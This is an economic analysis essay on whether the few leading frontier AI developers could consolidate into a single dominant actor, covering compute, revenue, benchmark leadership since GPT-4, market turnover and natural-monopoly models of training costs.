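# Could a Few Leading AI Developers Become One? The Forces Toward a Single Dominant Actor

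## What would it mean for a few AI leaders to become one?

A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. An organisation that trains models at or near the highest existing capability is called a frontier developer. At the end of 2026 the frontier developers form an oligopoly, in which a few companies lead and each has to take the others into account. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* calls the market "highly oligopolistic" but also reports active competition. The number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number offering the best quality available at one or more price points rose from two to eight in three years.

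A pole is an actor strong enough that the others must plan around it. It can be a company, a project or a state. AI has several poles today, and people worry about there being only one for quite different reasons. The OECD's economists are concerned with prices and whether new firms can still enter the market. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, takes seriously the larger possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, becomes a de facto world government. Both outcomes would leave "one actor", but evidence that one company will dominate a market may be very weak evidence that one project will govern the world.

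### The leaders in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest public models, with Google close behind. In November 2026, Anthropic's newest model ranked first with 65 points on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine tests (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with about 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Other measures rank the models differently. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) put Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models level at about 174 on an index from the research group Epoch AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of eleven fields, including chip design and biology.

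The choice of test affects the size of the gaps between models even more than their order. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for AI, collected ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 votes in 100. DeepSeek of China, 79 points behind Anthropic, would still win about 39 in 100 against it. The gaps are wider on harder questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on scientific research tasks in October, GPT-6 Astra passed 63% of them and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed 34%. But Kimi came first on one of the coding tests, and six models from five developers shared the first places across all nine tests. A claim about a lead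 therefore needs a unit, either of capability (points on a test) or of time (months behind), and preferably the name of the test.

People also count developers' computing power, or compute. The figures here come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers the five American developers with the most compute. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

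| Developer | Models | Compute in use, December 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | Mostly rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | Its parent's |
| Anthropic | Claude | 1,190 (842–1,717) | Mostly rented, chiefly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Muse | 996 (606–1,638) | Its parent's |
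| SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | Grok | 615 (551–700) | Its parent's |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. None of the five developers is close to having most of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, and that the five together probably had less than half.

Revenue is far more lopsided. Parekh puts Anthropic's at an annual rate of $81 billion in late November 2026. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of that month, about the same as two months before, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The Decoder reported that the two companies took 89% of all revenue among 34 leading AI start-ups earlier in the year, although part of that money goes to partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.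 The start-up figures exclude Google and Meta, which are much larger and can fund their AI from other businesses.

China's main AI developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and two big internet companies, Alibaba and ByteDance. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates annualised AI revenue at about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba and $500 million for DeepSeek, as reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Together the six earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. They are also short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI building programme at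 about 15–20% of American investment. The gap in capability is smaller, with Kimi scoring 46 in October when the leader scored 58.

### Capability, compute, revenue and power can come apart

An AI company can lead in some respects and trail in others. In November 2026, Anthropic had the top model on one well-known index and the highest revenue of any AI start-up. Yet at the end of 2025 it was using about a third less compute than OpenAI, and it owned very little of what it used. Google, which rents compute to Anthropic, owned more AI compute than anyone else by Epoch AI's estimate, but had only the third-best model in mid-November. These figures are not all from the same date, and Anthropic is catching up in compute, with its spending growing fourfold a year against threefold for OpenAI. Still, anyone who had used the number of chips each company had to predict which would have the top model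 would have been wrong.

Ownership of compute is becoming more concentrated, among companies that only partly overlap with the frontier developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Companies with that much capacity have some leverage over the developers that rent from them. How much depends on the contracts and on how easily a developer can switch providers.

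Political and military power differs from the other kinds because a government can have it without training any model. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described a White House plan to vet frontier models before companies release them widely. A state that can hold back a release has power over the best model in the world, whoever built it, while the company has no comparable power over the state, at least for now.

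### One pole, at three levels

"One dominant actor" can describe at least three situations:

1. **One company in a country.** A single American developer outgrows or absorbs the other American ones, say, while several developers carry on in China. This is monopoly in the ordinary sense.
2. **One project per country.** The American and Chinese governments each combine their developers into a national effort. Neither effort has a rival at home, and the world has two poles.
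3. **One actor in the world.** No other company or state is able to check it.

Going from a national monopoly to a world with one pole is a different kind of step from consolidation within a country. Forethought's researchers compare a private company, a single government's project and a consortium of governments, and think the company is the least likely to end up ruling. Its own government starts with far more force, can watch what the company is doing, and can seize it once the danger is clear. A government project avoids that problem, but its foreign rivals could threaten war or cut off parts that chip factories need. A consortium would face fewer such rivals and might contain the whole chip supply chain. If this is right, a company's dominance of American AI might be the last step before a state project, and there would be one American pole in either case.

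In the extreme case, one developer would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Forethought's argument that an AI project could gain one depends on a big assumption, that AI will start improving AI so quickly, for so long and with so little outside help that nobody else can respond in time. Forethought says that we do not know how fast, sustained or concentrated such a process would be, and presents the note as work in progress. The argument is a reason to keep the worldwide case on the list, but it gives little indication of how likely that case is.

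### Outgrowing, combining, dropping out

There are also different ways to get from several actors to one. The most discussed is that one of them outgrows the rest. This usually requires increasing returns, meaning that being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. If these returns are strong enough, a market can tip from several viable rivals to one or two. The OECD's brief lists tipping as a risk mainly for applications built on AI models, where users get locked in. For the models themselves, it lists durable leadership through cumulative learning as a risk, and reports that a place at the economic frontier has so far lasted only a few months.

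Actors can also combine through a merger, a partnership or a government order. This doesn't require any of them to be ahead, since two equal companies can become one on the day they sign an agreement.

A single leader could also emerge because its rivals drop out, in which case it may not be especially strong. Rivals would most likely drop out for lack of money. Landymore writes that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and was reportedly struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. At the time, it had the first or second best public model by every index mentioned above. OpenAI may well find the money, but its example shows that a developer could leave the frontier for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its models. A developer that left could rent all its computing capacity to the remaining rivals, which would help them grow. SpaceX already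 rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google while still developing its own models.

If one developer outgrows the others, the gap between them should widen over several generations of models. A merger or a nationalisation could happen without any such warning, and test scores would not be a good way to detect one.

### A simple model of the gap

A small equation helps to keep the forces apart. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let D be the capability gap between the leader and its nearest follower, in points on some test. Being ahead widens the gap at a rate a, and catching up closes it at a rate s, both in proportion to the gap that already exists. Then the gap changes at the rate

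dD/dt = (a − s) × D,

and a gap that starts at D₀ has grown or shrunk to D₀ × e^((a − s)t) after t years.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were about three points apart in November. If a is 0.9 a year and s is 0.2, a − s is +0.7 and a three-point gap doubles about every year, reaching six points after one year, twelve after two and more than twenty-four after three. If the two values are swapped, a − s is −0.7 and the gap halves about every year, leaving less than one point after two years. If a and s are equal, the leader stays three points ahead indefinitely.

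The outcome depends on the difference between the two rates. Evidence that leaders enjoy increasing returns shows only that a is above zero. If a is 0.9 but s is 1.6, the gap halves each year even though being ahead helps a great deal. The size of the difference also determines how fast a lead grows. At a − s = +0.1, a lead takes about seven years to double, which leaves plenty of time for other events to change the outcome.

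The equation works for a lead measured in capability but not for one measured in months. Even a follower that makes no progress falls only twelve months further behind each year, so a lead in time cannot keep doubling. When progress speeds up, a lead can grow in capability while shrinking in time. A six-point gap is six months of progress when the frontier advances twelve points a year, but only three months when it advances twenty-four.

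The equation also doesn't allow overtaking, since a positive gap stays positive, but real leads change hands. Earlier in the autumn OpenAI led Anthropic by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's index, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late November they were level. We can treat each new model as a random shock to D. When s is larger than a, the shocks fade and the lead keeps changing hands. When a is larger, the lead from one lucky, well-timed release can grow and become permanent, even if the winner started out no better than its rivals.

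Most of the forces that people expect to produce a single leader would raise a. Bigger training budgets raise a if only the leader can afford them. Revenue that pays for the next model also raises a, and data from users may too. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, build and test better AI systems, could have a larger effect on a than any of these, but it also raises s if followers can rent equally good systems. Spillovers raise s. A spillover is knowledge or capability that passes from a leader to its followers, with or without the leader's consent, through published papers, engineers who change jobs, models that anyone may download, or a rival's model trained on the outputs of a stronger one. A leader can try to lower s by keeping its best model to itself, but it gives up some sales by doing so.

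Neither rate covers mergers, government takeovers or bankruptcies, which change the number of actors suddenly and make D jump. If Anthropic and OpenAI had merged in mid-November, the leader's margin over its nearest rival on the Artificial Analysis index would have grown from about three points to five because Google would have become the runner-up, even though no model had improved.

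## Has any lead in frontier AI lasted since GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and for 352 days no other public model scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that the longest run since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and that the median run after GPT-4 is about seven weeks. Leads have lasted a good deal longer when counted by developer instead of by model, because a company that replaces its own best model hasn't lost its lead.

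### Who has led, and for how long

The ECI puts more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its score on that test, and it estimates all the curves and capabilities together. The numbers are arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), but a one-point gap should mean the same anywhere on the scale. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, a one-point lead equals a little under a month of progress.

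The table groups the record-setting models by developer, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The margin is the lead over the best model from any other developer.

| In first place from | Developer and models | Days in first place | Widest margin (points) | Margin just before losing first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI: GPT-4 | 352 | 16.5 | 5.1 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic: Claude 3 Opus | 40 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
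| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI: o1-mini, o1 | about 200 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Late March 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI: o3 to GPT-5 Pro | 216 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google: Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
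| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 | about 80 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| About 1 September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | about 70 | 2 | unknown |
| November 2026 | Level: Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 0 | – |

The last two rows use later, rounded scores. Lee reported 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and Parekh gave 174 for both companies' best models in late November. The date in the second-to-last row is approximate because GPT-6 Astra was missing from Epoch AI's data on 1 September, but Artificial Analysis had test results for it by 4 September.

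Up to that point OpenAI had held first place on about 80% of all days since GPT-4 came out, Anthropic on 16% and Google on 3%. If we leave out GPT-4's long run, OpenAI's share is 73%. The top model changed 17 times between March 2023 and September 2026, and in eight of those changes one OpenAI model replaced another. No unbroken lead since GPT-4's has lasted a year, by a model or by a developer. But OpenAI has repeatedly regained first place, and has three times held it for six or seven months while its rivals kept releasing new flagships.

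Two details make OpenAI's record slightly less impressive. First, GPT-4 stayed in the lead so long partly because the whole field, including OpenAI, progressed slowly that year. OpenAI's next big release, GPT-4 Turbo, scored slightly lower than the original GPT-4 until an update in April 2024. Second, many of OpenAI's later record scores belong to "Pro" versions, which use more computing on each answer. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic's best model, but the ordinary GPT-5.5 was only 2.7 points ahead.

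### How firm are the dates?

Many of these changes of leader are uncertain because the score differences are small. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5, which replaced it as leader. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

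Epoch AI also recalculates every score as new models and tests come in, which can change who led in the past. In the June 2026 version, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3, so Anthropic had not taken first place and OpenAI had led since December. In an older version, with data to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points above GPT-5.2. In the September 2026 version, GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which is also included, is further ahead. Without these changes, Google's 23 days in first place could easily have been two or three months.

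Other measures show the same broad pattern but differ in the details. The Artificial Analysis index also shows GPT-4 leading for about a year, followed by brief leads for Anthropic and Google in 2024, a large jump with o1, and more frequent changes of leader after that. In March 2026, Anthropic was first in the Arena ratings, but OpenAI was 3.6 points ahead on the ECI.

The leader also depends on the subject. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Two months later, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across their eleven fields but judged it bad at software engineering. Anthropic's advantage in programming may therefore last longer than any developer's overall lead.

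### More sellers, lower prices and restless customers

The OECD measures competition for buyers rather than which model has the top score. Each month, its economists score the quality of text models that customers can use through the cloud, using a weighted set of common benchmarks, and record each model's price per token (a token is a fragment of a word). The models that offer the best quality available at their price form what they call the AI Economic Frontier. The rise from two developers to eight refers to those with a model on this frontier.

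Between January 2024 and April 2026, the field grew from 9 developers to 47 and from 22 active text models to 453, while the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for such models fell by nearly 80%. This is good evidence that no single seller can charge what it likes. It is weaker evidence about the race for the most capable model, because a cheap model of middling quality can be on the economic frontier. Eight developers have models on that frontier, but only three have ever led the ECI.

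Lower prices per token don't always make the work cheaper. The OECD points out that AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. Claude Fable 5.2 is an extreme case. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in the tests that put it first on the Artificial Analysis index, and used almost four times as many tokens as the median model. A lead in test scores can therefore come partly from spending more on each answer.

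Data on which models customers use are harder to get. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can call models from many companies. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025. Google then rose to just above 40% by the middle of the year, and DeepSeek reached 20% at its height. In late August, xAI took a large share from both Google and Anthropic with Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. The ten most-used models of December 2025 had about 60% of all usage, and none of them existed in February of that year.

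OpenAI had the top ECI score for most of 2025 but never the largest share on OpenRouter. This is partly because OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and anyone who only wants OpenAI's models can buy them from OpenAI or Microsoft. Microsoft's service handled about 100 trillion tokens in one quarter of 2025, roughly as many as OpenRouter did all year. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating their figures as shares of the world market. Still, the figures show that customers who can switch easily don't simply buy the most capable model. Even at the 90th percentile of usage, the models were well below the best available.

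In the same data, a new model often takes its users from the same company's older model. Each new version of Anthropic's Sonnet, for example, drew its users mainly from the previous one. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, on a 2026 workshop of economists, likewise reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from another developer's users. More than half of the firms in Microsoft's data used only one model in a given month, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their usage. Every model on a list of top models can be replaced in ten months while many customers stay with their supplier.

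Most of the new entrants also publish their models for anyone to run. In December 2025, OpenRouter had 75 developers of such models and 10 developers of closed ones, and the number of closed-model developers had not changed since April. In the 2026 version of their paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again report frequent turnover and entry led by open models. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so these entrants put pressure on prices more than they compete for first place.

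### Three tests of turnover

People who say that AI is "competitive" or "consolidating" often have different tests in mind, and the evidence gives a different answer to each.

The leading developer changed nine times from March 2023 to June 2026, and at least once more by the autumn. On 1 September 2025, for example, Anthropic was fifth, behind OpenAI, xAI, Google and Alibaba, and its best model was 5.6 points behind OpenAI's. Nine months later Anthropic was first, at least on the September 2026 scores.

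**Does the gap grow?** There is no steady trend, and it is easy to find one by choosing the dates. OpenAI led by 7.5 points in December 2024 and by 2.0 a year later, which looks like rapid catching up. It led by 2.4 points in April 2025 and by 5.8 a year later, which looks like a leader pulling away. A comparison at fixed dates and several ranks is fairer:

| Distance behind the first developer (points) | 1 September 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
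|---|---|---|
| Second | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Third | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Sixth | 8.0 | 6.3 |

The second and sixth developers had both moved closer to the first, but a gap had opened behind the top two, equal to about four months of progress at the recent pace. If that gap keeps growing, the field will narrow to two developers before it narrows to one. By November, Google was back within five points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, though a point on that index is not equivalent to a point on the ECI.

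Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the ECI since GPT-4. Other well-funded developers, including xAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have never led it, though xAI came within 0.6 points of the lead in July 2025 before falling back.

A field can pass the first test and fail the third for many years. Three firms can take turns in the lead while a fourth finds it very hard to join them, and each time one of the three drops out or merges, fewer are left. Turnover among incumbents is a reason to worry less about monopoly today, but it is weak evidence of whether the number of incumbents will hold.

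### Does turnover show that leads do not reinforce themselves?

There are four good reasons to think that being ahead may still help a developer get further ahead, even though the leader keeps changing.

The public record leaves out models that developers keep to themselves. The OECD notes that Anthropic at first gave its Mythos models only to selected companies, on cybersecurity grounds. If an early Mythos was already better than OpenAI's public models in the spring of 2026, Anthropic was ahead for some of the 180 days credited to OpenAI in the table. Secrecy can hide a lead for a while, but a lead that kept growing should produce a wider margin with each public release, and Claude Fable 5 arrived in June less than a point from GPT-5.5 Pro. If developers stop selling models close to their best, however, public scores will be weak evidence of who is ahead.

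Benchmarks also saturate. When two models both score near 100%, the test can't show which is better, and a large gap may look small. The ECI partly fixes this by adding harder tests and giving most weight to the informative ones. If a ceiling were making the leaders look closer than they are, the top score should be flattening, but it has kept rising at about the same rate for two years. Developers can also tune their models to the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, in which case the leaders' true advantage over them is larger than the scores suggest. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when Epoch AI gave six models its own tasks, all of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, fell short of its standard for an employee.

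The most serious problem, in my reader's place, would be release dates.

Suppose two equally good developers each release a model every four months, taking turns, while the frontier advances 14 points a year. Each new model will beat the other company's last one by about 14 × 2/12 = 2.3 points, and first place will change hands every two months, although neither company ever gains on the other. The nine real changes of leader between March 2023 and June 2026 look similar, with the new leader ahead of the old one by a median of 2.0 points. So most of these changes are not evidence that a trailing developer caught up. They do limit how far ahead any of the displaced leaders could have been, because a leader ahead of a rival by more than the rival's next improvement would have kept first place.

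Finally, the market could still tip after a few years of turnover. The OECD cites search engines and social media as markets where competition eroded gradually, and warns that AI could go the same way. Under the simple model of the gap, three and a half years of data can't rule out weak reinforcement. If being ahead widened a gap by only 10% a year more than catching up closed it, a two-point lead would grow by 0.2 points in a year, which nobody could detect when a single release moves the top score by two points or more. The data do count against strong reinforcement. At a net rate of 0.7 a year, OpenAI's 7.5-point lead of December 2024 should have grown to about 15 points by December 2025, but it shrank to 2.0.

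The record is therefore evidence against the claim that forces already at work in these years, such as larger budgets, revenue and data from users, push strongly toward a single dominant developer. It is much weaker evidence against forces that have only begun to operate, or that start only above some level of cost or capability. It also gives little help in spotting a turning point early. By late May 2026, OpenAI had stayed in first place through four months of new flagship models from Anthropic and Google, and its lead had grown from 2.0 points in December to 4.0. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 twelve days later eliminated that lead.

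## Do rising training costs leave room for only one developer?

OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, and would have spent the same if nobody had used it. Training is therefore a fixed cost, meaning one that doesn't depend on how much a company sells. Running the finished model, known as inference, has a marginal cost, which is the extra cost of each additional answer. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives a price of $1 for 100,000 tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was probably close to what those tokens cost the company.

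High fixed and low marginal costs favour large sellers. Training that costs $100 million adds $100 to the cost of each answer if the developer sells a million answers, but only one cent if it sells ten billion. If training keeps getting more expensive, the argument goes, eventually only one company will sell enough answers to pay for it.

Public estimates of training costs are rough. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and note that such figures usually leave out the trial runs before the final training run. There is only speculation about the cost of GPT-5 in 2025, with guesses of up to about $1 billion. In late 2024, DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was much better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million, not counting the research that came first.

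The growth rate is just as uncertain. Korinek and Vipra use a historical estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems grew by a factor of 3.09 each year. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, training compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year while each dollar buys 25% more computing than the year before, so the cost of a training run doubles every year. Starting from Gemini Ultra's $130 million, a training run in 2030 would cost about $350 billion at the faster rate and about $17 billion at the slower one.

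### When one firm is cheaper than two

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can make any total quantity more cheaply than two or more firms could make it between them. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give the formal test in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), following the economist William Baumol. If C(Q) is the cost of making a quantity Q, then cost is subadditive when

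C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of splitting the total.

Suppose a developer pays F to train a model and c for each answer. One firm selling Q answers pays F + cQ. Two firms that split the same sales pay 2F + cQ, because both have to train a model. The single firm saves F, no matter how small F is or how large the market. Almost any software is a natural monopoly by this test, including games that have thousands of competitors, so the size of the saving matters more. Goldstein and Salib use round figures for OpenAI of $1 billion for training and $5 billion for inference. At those figures, one firm would spend $6 billion and two would spend $7 billion, about 17% more.

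The answer can change if marginal cost rises with output. In Goldstein and Salib's example, a ping-pong ball factory reaches capacity, and a second company may be able to add another factory more cheaply than the first company can. We can model the rising marginal cost by adding a term dQ² to each firm's cost, where Q is that firm's output. To produce a total of Q, one firm then pays F + cQ + dQ², while two equal firms together pay 2F + cQ + dQ²/2. The single firm is cheaper only while dQ²/2 is less than F. If F is 1 and d is 0.02, total output must be below 10.

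Subadditivity also does not determine how many firms there will be. Two firms can survive in a natural monopoly if customers pay enough to cover both firms' fixed costs.

### How many firms can the market pay for?

Take a market of size S in which demand is linear: at price p, customers buy S(a − p) answers, where a is the price at which they would stop buying. There are N identical firms. Each decides how much to sell, and the price settles where everything sells (economists call this Cournot competition). Each firm then sells S(a − c)/(N + 1) answers and earns (a − c)/(N + 1) on each one above its marginal cost. Multiplying the two gives its profit before fixed costs:

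S(a − c)²/(N + 1)².

If anyone may enter, new firms arrive until this profit only just covers F. Rearranging gives

N + 1 = (a − c) × √(S/F).

So the number of firms plus one is proportional to the square root of the ratio of market size to fixed cost. In the table, market size means S(a − c)², in billions of dollars.

| Market size | Fixed cost per firm | N + 1 | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
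| 36 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 144 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 36 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

If the fixed cost quadruples and nothing else changes, the number of firms falls from five to two, but all five remain if the market quadruples as well. For only one of the five to remain, the fixed cost has to increase ninefold relative to the size of the market.

Five firms is not necessarily the best number. They train five models where one would do, but competition between them keeps the price closer to marginal cost. Mankiw and Whinston showed in 1986 that free entry does not always produce the efficient number of firms, because an entrant duplicates fixed costs and takes some of its sales from existing firms. *A Strategic Freight Market Model for Liner Shipping* (2026) applies this result to shipping.

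The example also assumes fairly mild competition. If the firms sold identical products and undercut one another on price (Bertrand competition), two firms would be enough to push the price down to marginal cost. Neither could then recover its fixed cost, so the market would have room for only one firm even if F were small. Korinek and Vipra thought AI was close to this in 2024, with prices that barely covered the cost of inference. Price competition is less severe when products differ. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a customer might pay for both Claude and ChatGPT indefinitely because one is better at code and the other at mathematics.

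### When firms choose their own fixed costs

So far we have treated F as a given number, like the cost of the smallest factory that works, but developers choose how much to spend on training. OpenAI doesn't have to spend $1 billion on a training run, since a company can now train a model better than GPT-4 for a few million dollars. Frontier developers spend far more because they want better models than their rivals'.

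The economist John Sutton built a theory around this distinction in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, which means that technology sets them, and where these dominate, a bigger market supports more firms. Others are endogenous, which means that firms choose how much to spend, for example on research or advertising, to make customers prefer their product. A better product earns more in a bigger market, so every firm spends more on quality as the market grows. Fixed costs then rise with the market, which can stay concentrated however large it becomes.

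A simple version of Sutton's model shows how strong this effect can be. Let total customer spending be S, and let a product of quality u cost u^β to develop, so that doubling quality multiplies the cost by 2^β. With N equal firms, each earns S/N² before development costs, and free entry makes it spend all of that on quality. For no firm to gain by spending a little more or less than the others, N must satisfy

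N + 1/N − 2 = β/2.

The number of firms in this equation does not depend on market size. If the market quadruples, each firm's development budget quadruples too, and the number of firms stays the same. The number depends on how fast development costs rise with quality. If doubling quality doubles the cost, there is room for two firms. If it multiplies the cost by about six, there is room for three, and if by about 84, there is room for five. When costs rise faster with quality, a firm gains less by outspending its rivals, so more of them survive.

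If AI works like this, bigger training budgets don't show that the number of developers is about to fall, because budgets grow partly in response to the market's growth. By the same reasoning, a huge market for AI won't necessarily support many frontier developers.

The record so far fits Sutton's model fairly well. Training costs have risen perhaps tenfold since GPT-4 and the market has grown enormously, while the same three developers have shared first place. The wider field has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares and is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to about 2,090 three years later, equivalent to a change from about two equal firms to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. But this record covers only three years, and investors have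 been covering large losses throughout, whereas Sutton's model describes firms that cover their costs from their own revenue.

### The case for natural monopoly, and a reply

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made an early version of the case in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). Narechania concluded from the falling average cost of a query that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, especially where development and computing costs are very high and network effects are strong. He conceded that software is cheap to develop compared with a power plant and a grid, so duplicating it wastes less. Rising training costs have since weakened that point for frontier AI. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman extended the concern to the whole supply chain, including chips and cloud computing.

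In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the best models to tend towards natural monopoly and the market for less advanced models to stay intensely competitive. When they revised the paper a year later, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and their conclusion was more cautious. Rising investment requirements were quickly reducing the number of firms that a market of a given size could support, but the market was growing too, and they couldn't tell which would grow faster (whether S/F in the free-entry example would rise or fall).

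A RAND study by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), considers criteria including economies of scale and scope, sunk costs, network effects and whether the products are interchangeable. It counts training compute, data and research as fixed costs, and inference as a less significant variable cost.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. In their example, OpenAI spends $6 billion and takes in more than $10 billion in revenue, so fixed costs are not keeping competitors out. They add that followers can imitate a frontier model cheaply, which could shorten any lead.

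This is a good argument about how many firms the market can pay for, but it doesn't show that AI fails the formal test, since one firm would still save the cost of a second training run. Its figures are weaker. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of the accounts. Those costs are more than five times the $6 billion in Goldstein and Salib's example. Goldstein and Salib say that developers' losses probably come from research and growth, not from past investments that failed. That may well be right, but research is a fixed cost too, because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for the experiments behind a successful training run as well as the run itself.

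Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing allows a better check. The company took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the compute went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

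| | Goldstein and Salib's example | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $10 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Training and research | $1 billion (one training run) | Over $4.4 billion (compute only) |
| Serving customers | $5 billion | Under $3 billion (compute only) |

In the example, the variable cost is five times the fixed cost. At Anthropic, the fixed cost is at least 1.5 times the variable cost. A second Anthropic splitting the same customers would add more than 50% to the total compute bill, compared with 17% in the example. Duplication is therefore much more wasteful than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

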